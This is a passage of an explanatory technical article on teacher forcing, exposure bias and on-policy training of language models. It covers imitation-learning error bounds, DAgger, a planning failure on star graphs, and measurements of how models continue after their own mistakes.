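# Why on-policy training matters: error correction, self-knowledge and the gap between training and use

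## What is teacher forcing, and what does training on a model's own samples change?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a single character. The model takes the prefix, which is all of the text so far, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the next step, called sampling, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text. A complete text produced this way is called a rollout. The model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given any prefix.

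Developers mostly train language models on text that the models did not write, such as web pages, books, computer code and worked answers to questions. They adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next. Throughout this training, the model predicts each token from a prefix written by another author. In use, once the model has begun its answer, the prefix also contains a growing number of its own tokens, including any errors. On-policy training removes this difference by training the model on text it wrote itself. Proponents argue that it also teaches a model to correct its mistakes and gives it a better idea of what it does not know.

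### The teacher-forced loss

Take a reference text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and write $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as it can. For next-token prediction the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. This is teacher forcing because the part after the bar contains the true earlier tokens, even where the model would have predicted different ones.

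The term "teacher forcing" comes from work on recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next. In *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, Williams and Zipser (1989) described a technique, already in frequent use, of replacing a unit's actual output with the correct one before the network computed its next steps. They wrote, "We call this technique teacher forcing" (quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*).

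Teacher forcing is now standard mainly because it is fast. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design in which causal masking lets each position draw only on earlier positions. Since the whole reference text is available from the start, the computer can work out the predictions for all positions in a single parallel pass. Generation has to go one token at a time, because the model cannot predict token 50 until token 49 exists. The LessWrong post *llms are trained to assume their output is perfect* gives the example of a 1,024-character text, which takes one step under teacher forcing and 1,024 steps to generate.

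A model also needs a good starting point before it can learn from its own samples. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) considers a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which makes between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ possible sentences. A model that starts out writing at random will almost never produce a good one to reinforce. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a model already trained on reference text and gradually moved it towards its own predictions. Developers today also train on reference text first and on the model's own samples afterwards.

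### One sum, in training and in use

Suppose the task is 1+2+3, the reference solution reads "1+2=3, 3+3=6, so 6", and each symbol is a token. After "1+2=" the model gives "3" a probability of 0.90 and "4" a probability of 0.06 (the numbers are made up). In training, the loss at this position is $-\log 0.90$, about 0.105, and the update raises the probability of "3" a little. The prefix at the next position is "1+2=3", and it would be the same even if the model had given "4" a much higher probability than "3".

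In use, the model writes "4" about six times in a hundred, and from there the prefixes part:

| Next thing to write | Prefix in training | Prefix in use, after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the first addition | 1+2= | 1+2= |
| Second addition | 1+2=3, | 1+2=4, |
| Result of the second addition | 1+2=3, 3+3= | 1+2=4, 4+3= |
| Final answer | 1+2=3, 3+3=6, so | 1+2=4, 4+3=7, so |

Each step after the slip in the right-hand column can be correct in itself, as 4+3=7 is, and the answer will still be wrong. A useful continuation would be something like "wait, 1+2 is 3", but the reference solution contains no such phrase because its author made no mistake.

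In the position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that the model never learns to recover from failure because training resets the input to the truth after every wrong prediction. "Never" is too strong for teacher forcing in general. The method puts whatever the reference text contains into the prefix, and people's writing contains plenty of errors that someone later corrects. The argument is strongest for training sets that contain only clean, correct solutions. But even a set full of mistakes and corrections would show the model other authors' mistakes rather than its own.

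A low training loss can also mislead for a reason unrelated to unfamiliar prefixes, which is that small chances of error compound over a long output. The LessWrong post gives the example of a longer sum whose worked solution runs to 142 characters, and a model with an average loss of 0.01, or roughly 99% probability on each correct character. The chance that the model writes the whole solution correctly is $0.99^{142}$, about 24%. This calculation uses only probabilities computed on true prefixes, so the result would be the same for a model that recovered well from its own mistakes. The argument about training depends on whether the model gets back on course or drifts further away in the other 76% of attempts. The post counts all of them as failures, though it notes that a sum in which every token depends on every earlier one is an unusually bad case.

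### Who wrote the prefix?

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the mismatch and warned that early mistakes could grow, because they may take the model into situations it never met in training. Ranzato and colleagues gave the problem its usual name, exposure bias: training exposes the model to reference prefixes, and use confronts it with prefixes of its own. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with prejudice.)

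Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat each prefix as a state in which the model has to act. Write $s$ for a prefix and $\ell(s)$ for how badly the model continues it. In simplified form, teacher forcing minimises the average of $\ell(s)$ over prefixes from the data, while the quality of the model in use depends on the average over prefixes that the model produces:

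$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{data}}}[\ell(s)] \quad \text{in training}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\theta}}[\ell(s)] \quad \text{in use}.$$

On-policy training takes its prefixes from $d_\theta$, so it trains on rollouts from the current version of the model. Off-policy training takes them from any other source, such as people, another model, or an older version of the same model. Training is often slightly off-policy because developers sample a batch of rollouts and then make several updates on it, so the later updates use rollouts from a slightly outdated version of the model. Loss functions often compensate by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled.

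On-policy training closes the gap between training and use because the model writes the text it trains on. Teacher forcing and parallel training usually occur together, but on-policy methods use the same parallel pass. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a recipe in which the model first samples complete rollouts token by token, which is slow. Each token then gets a score, and one forward and backward pass over the finished text computes the update. During that pass the earlier tokens are fixed inputs, exactly as they are under teacher forcing. The same is true when a developer has a model answer a thousand questions, keeps the correct answers and fine-tunes on them. In that case, even the loss formula is unchanged.

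The source of the prefix can also differ from the source of the target, meaning the token or score that training pushes the model towards. In scheduled sampling, the remedy that Bengio and colleagues proposed, the model sees either the true previous token or one it has sampled. The choice is random at each position, and the model's own tokens become more frequent as training goes on. The target, however, always comes from the reference. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this can train the model to repeat a word. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is "walk" again.

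Training on a model's own samples had mixed results on image captions. Scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing true tokens with random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so a little of the gain came from noise of any kind. A model that saw only its own samples from the start of training scored only 11.2. So training a model on prefixes it wrote itself helps little unless the feedback fits those prefixes.

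### The main training methods compared

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, is teacher forcing on a large, general body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues teacher forcing on chosen example answers. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, or learning to act by predicting what an expert did in the situations the expert met. Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Its usual form is direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the model's own rollouts more or less likely according to a score. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the text and a teacher model scores each token.

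| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people | Dense: a target at every token |
| SFT | People or another model; sometimes the model itself | Dense: a target at every token |
| Preference training | People, other models or the model itself | Sparse: one comparison per pair |
| RL | The model itself | Sparse: usually one score per rollout |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Dense: a teacher's score at every token |

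The sum above shows why dense feedback matters. If the model writes "1+2=4, 4+3=7, so 7", RL with a check on the final answer marks the whole rollout wrong, without separating the bad "4" from the correct step after it. A competent teacher model would give the "4" a very low probability and the later "7" a fairly high one. Thinking Machines shows this in a real rollout on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

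These are the usual arrangements, but some of the entries can change. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that many code and mathematics environments return error messages or a judge's comments along with the verdict, and uses that text to make the feedback denser. The teacher also doesn't have to be a bigger model. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the teacher and student start from the same parameters but receive different context.

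Training on preference pairs is on-policy if the current model writes both answers and a judge picks the better one. If the pairs come from an existing collection of other models' answers, the training is off-policy, although the DPO formula is the same. Pairs can also be mixed, as in SPIN, a method Song and Zheng describe in which the model learns to tell its own generations from human references.

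"Distillation" also has more than one meaning. In its original sense, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. The word now also covers plain training on answers written by a stronger model. Without student rollouts, this training is off-policy, and Song and Zheng class it as teacher forcing on fixed text. A model wrote the text instead of a human, but the student still doesn't train on its own prefixes. SFT of this kind persists partly because, as *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) explains, many real tasks have no usable score, and developers have demonstrations instead.

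### Three claims about on-policy training

The case for training on a model's own samples rests on three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One criticism of teacher forcing is that errors compound in use. On this view, a model trained on reference prefixes does worse after its own mistakes, so its error rate climbs as the text gets longer. Under certain assumptions, theory allows total error to grow with the square of the length. Such a model might still be a nearly perfect next-token predictor, and a program that checks its steps and backtracks could correct its mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) makes a separate criticism, arguing that on some tasks teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place.

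Another claim is that a model must train on its own errors to learn to correct them. The LessWrong post suggests, and labels as speculation, that a model trained only on correct prefixes treats its own notes as correct, and that this is why Claude could get permanently stuck on a false note while playing Pokémon. Adding errors to the training text may not be enough to fix this. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports an attempt to plant mistakes and teach the model to fix them, which brought no significant improvement even on simple tasks. Planted errors differ from the model's own, and the claim that a model needs its own errors depends on how much that difference matters.

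The last claim is that a model needs training on its own answers to learn what it knows. A reference text reflects what its author knew. If the author states an obscure date with confidence, teacher forcing rewards the model for doing the same, even if the model had no way of knowing the date. The LessWrong post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* gives this as one reason fine-tuned assistants tend to be overconfident. Feedback on the model's own answers, by contrast, depends on which of them were right.

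"Self-knowledge" here covers several abilities. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Introspection is more demanding, because the model must report facts about itself by drawing on its internal states, not only on what its training text says about such models. A model could learn without introspection to abstain on every question about minor medieval bishops, because it usually gets them wrong.

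## Why might small errors grow when a model continues its own text?

Researchers studied this problem in robots and game-playing programs before language models made it prominent. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver will sooner or later drift a little towards the kerb. The driver never went there, so the recordings contain no example of steering back, and the program may drift further. The theory of these cases also applies to text because teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning.

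### Teacher forcing as imitation

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, set out the correspondence term by term. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. Write $d^*_t$ for the distribution of states that the expert meets at step $t$, and let $\ell(s)$ again measure how badly the learner does in state $s$. The loss for behaviour cloning is

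$$L_{\text{BC}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^*_t}[\ell(s)].$$

If $\ell(s)$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the actions $a$ that the expert might take, then estimating the whole sum from a collection of texts gives the teacher-forced loss of the previous section, averaged over those texts. The expert can be any process that produces text, even one that is bad at the task.

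A prefix changes only when the model adds a token to it, so a wrong token remains in the model's input for the rest of the text. Driving is different because a car's next position depends on the road and the tyres as well as on the steering.

### How one slip can cost up to T² 

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every wrong token. Suppose also that the expert has exactly one action for each state, so that any departure from it counts as an error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average error rate on the expert's states. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the learner's total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

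$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's own cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result and looked for a way around it.

A short argument shows where the square comes from. Until its first slip, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in one of the expert's states. The chance that the first slip comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate at that step on the expert's states. After the slip, the learner may be in a state that training never covered. In the worst case, that step and every later one cost the full 1, which makes $T-t+1$ in all. Adding up over the possible times of the first slip gives

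$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound grows with $T^2$ because the model can slip at any of $T$ steps, and each slip can spoil up to $T$ steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the sum on the left is 5.05. If each slip spoiled only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1.

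Arora and colleagues apply the same range to language models. The extra loss lies between $T\varepsilon$ if errors do not accumulate and $T^2\varepsilon$ in the worst case. Counting errors suits text less well, because a sentence usually has many good continuations and competent writers often choose different ones. They therefore replace the error count with the average of $\log(o/p_\theta)$, where $o$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the expert and the model give to a token. A model that matches the expert's probabilities exactly then scores zero. To reuse the old bound, they assume that this measure is at least as large as the error rate. For small mismatches it can be smaller, so for ordinary text $T^2\varepsilon$ is better read as a guide to the worst case than as a guarantee.

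### Recovery in a two-state chain

The worst case rests on the learner never getting back on course. To see how much depends on that, imagine a model that is always in one of two conditions, on track or off track. At each step an on-track model slips with probability $\varepsilon$, and an off-track model recovers with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the chance of being off track at step $t$, then

$$p_t = (1-p_{t-1})\,\varepsilon + p_{t-1}(1-r), \qquad p_0 = 0.$$

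The expected number of off-track steps is $p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T$.

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a model that never recovers ($r = 0$) is still on track at step $t$ only if it has not slipped at all, which has probability $0.999^t$. Those probabilities add up to 95.1 over 100 steps, so the model spends 4.9 steps off track on average. If it recovers with probability 0.5 per step, $p_t$ levels off within a few steps at $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+r)$, about 0.002, and the model spends about 0.2 steps off track on average. A rougher calculation gives the same answer, because the model slips about 0.1 times per text and each slip lasts $1/r = 2$ steps on average.

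| Chance of recovery per step | Off-track steps out of 100 | Off-track steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Making the text ten times longer multiplies the number of steps spent off track by 75 for the model that never recovers, but by 10 for the model with a one-in-two chance of recovering at each step. Even a one-in-twenty chance per step cuts the steps spent off track from 368 to 19 in a text of 1,000 steps.

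The model's error rate while it is on track is the same in every row. A test that uses only clean reference prefixes measures $\varepsilon$ but not $r$, so a low training loss is compatible with anything from 2 bad steps to 368.

Ross and colleagues cite an example of the pessimistic end of the table, a sequence-prediction problem that Kääriäinen constructed in 2006. In it, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length while $\varepsilon$ is small. Its formula is the one the two-state chain gives when $r$ equals $\varepsilon$. In that case, a model gets back on track only about as often as it slips, and with the numbers above it makes about 4.7 mistakes.

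### DAgger

If the trouble is that the expert's runs contain no recoveries, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states that the learner actually reaches. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to imitate those recordings.
2. Let the trained policy do the task itself, and record the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
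3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. Add the labelled states to everything collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

The expert in step 3 only gives labels, while the learner keeps control and lives with its own mistakes. (In a variant, the expert takes over for a random share of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data set with useless states.)

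The bound that goes with DAgger depends on a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Compare a run in which the learner acts for $t$ steps before the expert takes over with a run in which it acts for $t-1$. The only difference is one action, in a state that the learner reached by itself. That action adds at most $u$, and only when the learner and the expert disagree. Summing over all $T$ steps gives

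$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues show that DAgger finds a policy that nearly satisfies this after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

In the two-state chain, $u$ is about $1/r$, the average length of an excursion. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If even the expert can't recover from a wrong action, $u$ can be as large as $T$, the bound is again $T^2\varepsilon$, and DAgger guarantees nothing better than plain imitation. The better guarantee therefore depends on having an expert who can recover from mistakes, and DAgger gives the learner a way to learn that skill.

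Comparisons of $T^2\varepsilon$ with $T\varepsilon$ tend to rely on another unstated assumption, that $\varepsilon$ is about the same size in both bounds, even though it measures different errors. Plain imitation only has to predict the expert in states the expert visits. DAgger needs a single policy that predicts the expert well both in those states and in the messier ones that earlier versions of the learner reached. A small model may have a much higher error rate across this wider range of states, which would remove part of the gain. DAgger's proof also requires a loss function with a single well-behaved minimum, which neural networks generally lack.

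Ross and colleagues observed this mechanism when they tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, a linear controller learned to steer from a human player on a track with no barriers. Adding more recordings of the human did not reduce its falls, because the good laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples per round, the kart never fell off. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, had always jumped from further back, so no example showed what to do when right up against an obstacle. DAgger reached those positions and collected the right action for them, and Mario then got about 3,000 units along stages roughly 4,250 units long.

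The third test, on handwriting, is closer to text, and the gain was much smaller. The program read words letter by letter and used its own previous guess as a clue to the next letter. It identified 82% of letters without that clue, 83.6% when it trained with the true previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess did limited harm because the program still had the image of the next letter. In terms of the chain, $r$ was already high. A language model falls somewhere between Mario and the handwriting reader, since the original question stays in the prefix along with the model's mistakes.

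Applying DAgger to language models directly would require an expert who can supply the right next token for any half-written, partly mistaken answer. On-policy distillation uses a teacher model instead. Song and Zheng caution that the linear bound may not hold when a teacher model replaces the expert. If the student has written something bizarre enough, the prefix is unfamiliar to the teacher too, and the teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide to the next token.

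### The (1−ε)ⁿ argument

A simpler, popular argument reaches a starker conclusion. If each token is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a text of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This generalises the calculation in the previous section, where a 142-character sum with a 1% chance of error per character had a 24% chance of being entirely right. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* traces the argument to several authors, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who used it in a university lecture to criticise models that write one token at a time.

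The calculation correctly gives the probability that the model will reproduce a particular reference text exactly. This holds even if the errors are not independent, because each factor is already the probability of the right token given that all the earlier ones were right. The result is not the chance of a correct answer, though people sometimes read it that way.

Most questions have many correct answers. If the reference reads "the total is 6" and the model writes "the sum is 6", it has departed from the reference without making a mistake. Over a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose, even a perfect imitator of the author would almost never produce the same text twice.

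Even if $\varepsilon$ counts only real mistakes, the formula $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ assumes that the error rate is the same for every text, whereas errors tend to cluster in hard problems. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine problems in ten and gets 10% of characters wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of its 142-character solutions are flawless, while the formula gives 24%.

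The formula also counts any text with a mistake as a failure, even if the model recovers. In the two-state chain with 1,000 steps, the chance of a text with no mistakes is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, whether or not the model can recover. But the chance that the model is on track at the last step, where a final answer would usually appear, is 37% without recovery and 99.8% with a recovery rate of 0.5. The formula could still work if $\varepsilon$ were the probability of a mistake that the model never repairs, but the training loss doesn't measure that probability, which may be far smaller than the ordinary error rate.

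The argument holds only for tasks that leave no room for repair, such as a long calculation in a fixed format where every digit feeds into the next. In those tasks, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

### When length drops out of the bound

The $T^2$ bound describes how much damage a given error rate can do, but a developer wants to know how many example texts the model needs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this number can be independent of text length.

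They count whole texts instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the share of texts in which the learner and the expert disagree at least once. The simplest version of the argument assumes a deterministic expert and a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert. Training keeps a candidate that agrees with the expert on all $n$ examples. A candidate with a given $\rho$ passes that test with probability $(1-\rho)^n$. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, the chance that any candidate with $\rho$ above 1% passes is less than 5%. This bound is the same whether the examples are 100 tokens long or 10,000.

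The expert and the learner write the same text until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is writing. A value of $\rho$ established on the expert's texts in training therefore also holds for the learner's own texts in use. If the total score for a text lies between 0 and $R$, disagreeing can lower it by at most $R$, so the learner scores at most $R\rho$ below the expert on average.

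For training with the usual logarithmic loss, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the shortfall is no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length $T$ does not appear. The logarithmic loss matters because the guarantee then survives imperfect optimisation, and because a similar result holds when the expert's choices are partly random.

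This is consistent with the older bound. If slips are scattered thinly across texts, $\rho$ is about $T\varepsilon$, and with a score that can reach $T$, the product $R\rho$ is again $T^2\varepsilon$. But such a policy is also easy to detect, since it will slip in some of the examples. The examples therefore limit $\rho$, so $\varepsilon$ has to fall as the texts get longer.

How well this carries over depends on the conditions. The table shows how the number of examples must grow to keep the total shortfall below a fixed level.

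| Setting | One score per text | A score at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, same parameters at every step | No growth | Grows with $T$ |
| Random expert, same parameters at every step | No growth | Up to $T^2$ |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | Grows with $T$ | Grows with $T^2$ |

The most favourable column applies to much of what people ask of language models, because transformers use the same parameters at every position and a question with a right answer gives one score per text. Human writing is partly random, which slows learning, so the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. As long as there is only one score, this randomness does not make the shortfall depend on the text's length.

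The least plausible condition is that some setting of the model's parameters matches the expert exactly. People write with knowledge and purposes that a model may be unable to reproduce from the prefix. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at some rate per step, the factor of $T$ can return. Foster and colleagues also have a version of their result for inexact models that contains no $T$, but it measures the mismatch over whole texts, and that mismatch may increase with length.

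The result also assumes that the task stays equally complex as the text gets longer. Experiments by Foster and colleagues show why this matters. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps left the imitator's shortfall roughly unchanged or even reduced it. In the one language task, a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order by imitating an expert transformer of the same design, and its shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings are harder and require a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert's complexity did rise with length. That explanation is reasonable, but longer texts are usually harder in the same way, as when a longer proof has more to keep track of.

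In the same setting, Foster and colleagues prove that when steps share parameters and the model can represent the expert's policy, no method that queries the expert on the learner's states, such as DAgger, can improve on plain imitation for every class of policies. They also construct exceptions, including one in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern but a simple second move repairs any bad first move. Plain imitation has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair after a handful of attempts. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, though it resembles a familiar situation in which it is hard to avoid every mistake but easy to notice one afterwards.

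For language models, they conclude that growing errors probably come from the difficulty of learning an accurate model, because of the architecture, data or optimisation, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. This responds to LeCun's criticism, but only measurement can settle how large $\rho$ is for a real model on long texts.

### A plan the model never learns

So far we have assumed that teacher forcing produces a decent next-token predictor, and considered what happens when that predictor runs on its own output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, by Bachmann and Nagarajan, describes a task on which teacher forcing fails to produce a decent predictor.

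The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, which has several arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then gives the centre and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The answer is the list of nodes from the centre to the goal. For example, if the arms are 7→12→40→9, 7→31→5→66 and 7→88→63→20, the centre is 7. If the goal is 66, the answer is 7, 31, 5, 66.

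Reading backwards is easy because only one connection leads into 66, from 5, and only one leads into 5, from 31. In the forward direction, only the first move is difficult, because three connections leave 7 and the model has to determine where each arm ends before choosing one.

During teacher forcing, the model sees the true earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. Given 7 and 31, it can find the next node by looking up the single connection that leaves 31, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The model learns this simple lookup quickly, and the later nodes then contribute almost nothing to the loss. After that, the model can learn to plan only from predicting the first node.

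The first node is a poor source of training signal. To get it right by working backwards, the model has to chain together one lookup for every step along the arm, and a mistake in any of them gives a useless answer. Partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. Under the proof's assumptions, if there are $k$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, training has to search through on the order of $k^l$ combinations. With ten candidates and five steps, that is 100,000. If the later nodes had still needed planning, the model would have learned the lookups from them one at a time.

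Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three kinds of model on 200,000 examples each: a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All three fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, where $d$ is the number of arms, the same as picking an arm at random. They had learned only to look up the next node along an arm. When given a randomly chosen first node, they followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time on most graphs, whether or not it led to the goal.

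Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. In the first, the experimenters replaced the earlier answer nodes in the input with a meaningless filler token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The models then learned the task, including the first node, on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs they could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up on the same task, also notes that this method did not work consistently, but counts it as further evidence that teacher forcing is to blame. In the second change, the experimenters reversed the answer so that it ran from the goal to the centre. The model could then find each node with a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task.

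In this failure, the model makes its mistake at the first choice, with no drift leading up to it. The failure is easy to confuse with compounding error because both involve true prefixes and end in a wrong answer, and the two can also combine. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the missed early token as the start of a cascade, because in use the model must continue from a choice it never learned to make. In terms of the two-state chain, the model on the star graph slips at the first step with probability $1-1/d$ and has a recovery rate of zero because it cannot return from the wrong arm.

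It is unclear how often real tasks have this structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that fiction may have it, because an author decides on a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. They also point out that training on text that spells out the reasoning before the answer avoids the problem, when such text exists. A model that can first write "66 comes from 5, 5 comes from 31" makes several easy predictions instead of one hard one.

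The planning failure supports on-policy training less than it may seem to. Reversing the answers fixed it with ordinary teacher forcing, where the model trains on text it did not write. Letting the model practise on its own paths would not obviously help, since a score for reaching the goal would still only show whether the first node was right.

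## Do language models really do worse after their own mistakes?

The training loss doesn't measure how well a model recovers from its mistakes, so researchers have to compare how a model continues text without mistakes with how it continues flawed text. They have done this for encyclopedia articles, running sums, school mathematics, speech recordings and document search. The harm they measured ranges from about 1% to a doubling of the error rate.

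### Two reasons why one mistake might lead to another

On the usual account of exposure bias, a model continues flawed text badly because it met little of it in training. Call this unfamiliarity.

A model may also make more mistakes after its own because it continues flawed text accurately. If a page contains three arithmetic mistakes, its writer was probably careless and is likely to make more. A model that has learned to predict text should therefore predict more mistakes after the first few. In this case, which we can call faithful continuation, the prediction is sound, but the likely next token is no longer the correct one.

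If models do worse after a mistake because flawed prefixes are unfamiliar, practice on such prefixes should help, as should larger and more varied training sets. But models may also do worse because they faithfully continue text that contains a mistake. That tendency should persist or get worse as they become better predictors, unless some part of training favours correct answers over likely ones. Both effects can occur at once, and a drop in accuracy after a mistake could come from either.

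### Early measurements on Wikipedia articles

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, reasoned that if continuing its own text makes a model write worse, it should write better when it continues real text. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of a Wikipedia collection of about 100 million words. In each test, they gave the model 20 words from a real article, followed by 20 to 100 words from either the rest of the article or the model's own continuation. The model then wrote another 20 words, which automatic measures compared with articles the model had not seen.

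Real prefixes raised the scores by 1% at most, and the advantage hardly grew as the prefixes got longer. Human raters, who scored each continuation from 0 to 5, also found little difference in quality. With 60-word prefixes, their average score was 3.61 after real text and 3.59 after the model's own. The gap was wider for consistency with the preceding text (3.93 against 3.80), but it is harder to be consistent with a prefix that is itself a little incoherent.

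He and colleagues then damaged the prefixes on purpose by shuffling the words of the real text. The overlap score was 6% to 11% higher for unshuffled prefixes than for shuffled ones, so a bad enough prefix did hurt. But the further the model wrote past a shuffled prefix, the closer to normal its words scored. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops ordinary errors from building up.

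These scores ignore whether a continuation fits its prefix, which makes the test easy to pass. He and colleagues point out that a model that chose words without using the earlier text at all would show no exposure bias. Their Wikipedia model's apparent recovery may partly reflect weak use of the prefix. It returned to ordinary prose after a hundred shuffled words, whereas a very good predictor would probably have continued with more shuffled words.

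To check single predictions, one experiment trained a small model on text generated by a large model. The large model served as the expert, since it can supply next-word probabilities after any prefix. The experiment then compared the two models' probabilities for the next word. The mismatch was at most about 3% larger after the small model's own text than after the expert's. After shuffled text, it was nearly twice as large.

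Arora and colleagues measured the same kind of mismatch over longer texts and came to the opposite conclusion. They tested the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, against an expert, which was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. They measured the gap between the expert's probabilities and the model's at every step and added up the gaps. They then calculated what the total would have been if the gap at every step had been as small as it was on real prefixes, and counted anything above that as excess error.

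The excess grew almost in a straight line with length, and its size depended on how the program chose each token:

| Way of choosing the next token | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token (greedy search) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Keeping the five best partial texts (beam search) | 70% | 0.81 |
| At random, using the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
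| At random, with the probabilities evened out somewhat | 25% | 0.16 |

A figure caption in the paper gives over 70% for greedy search. Human text scored 0.03 for repetition. Under greedy search, the model could get stuck in a loop, and in one example it repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December.

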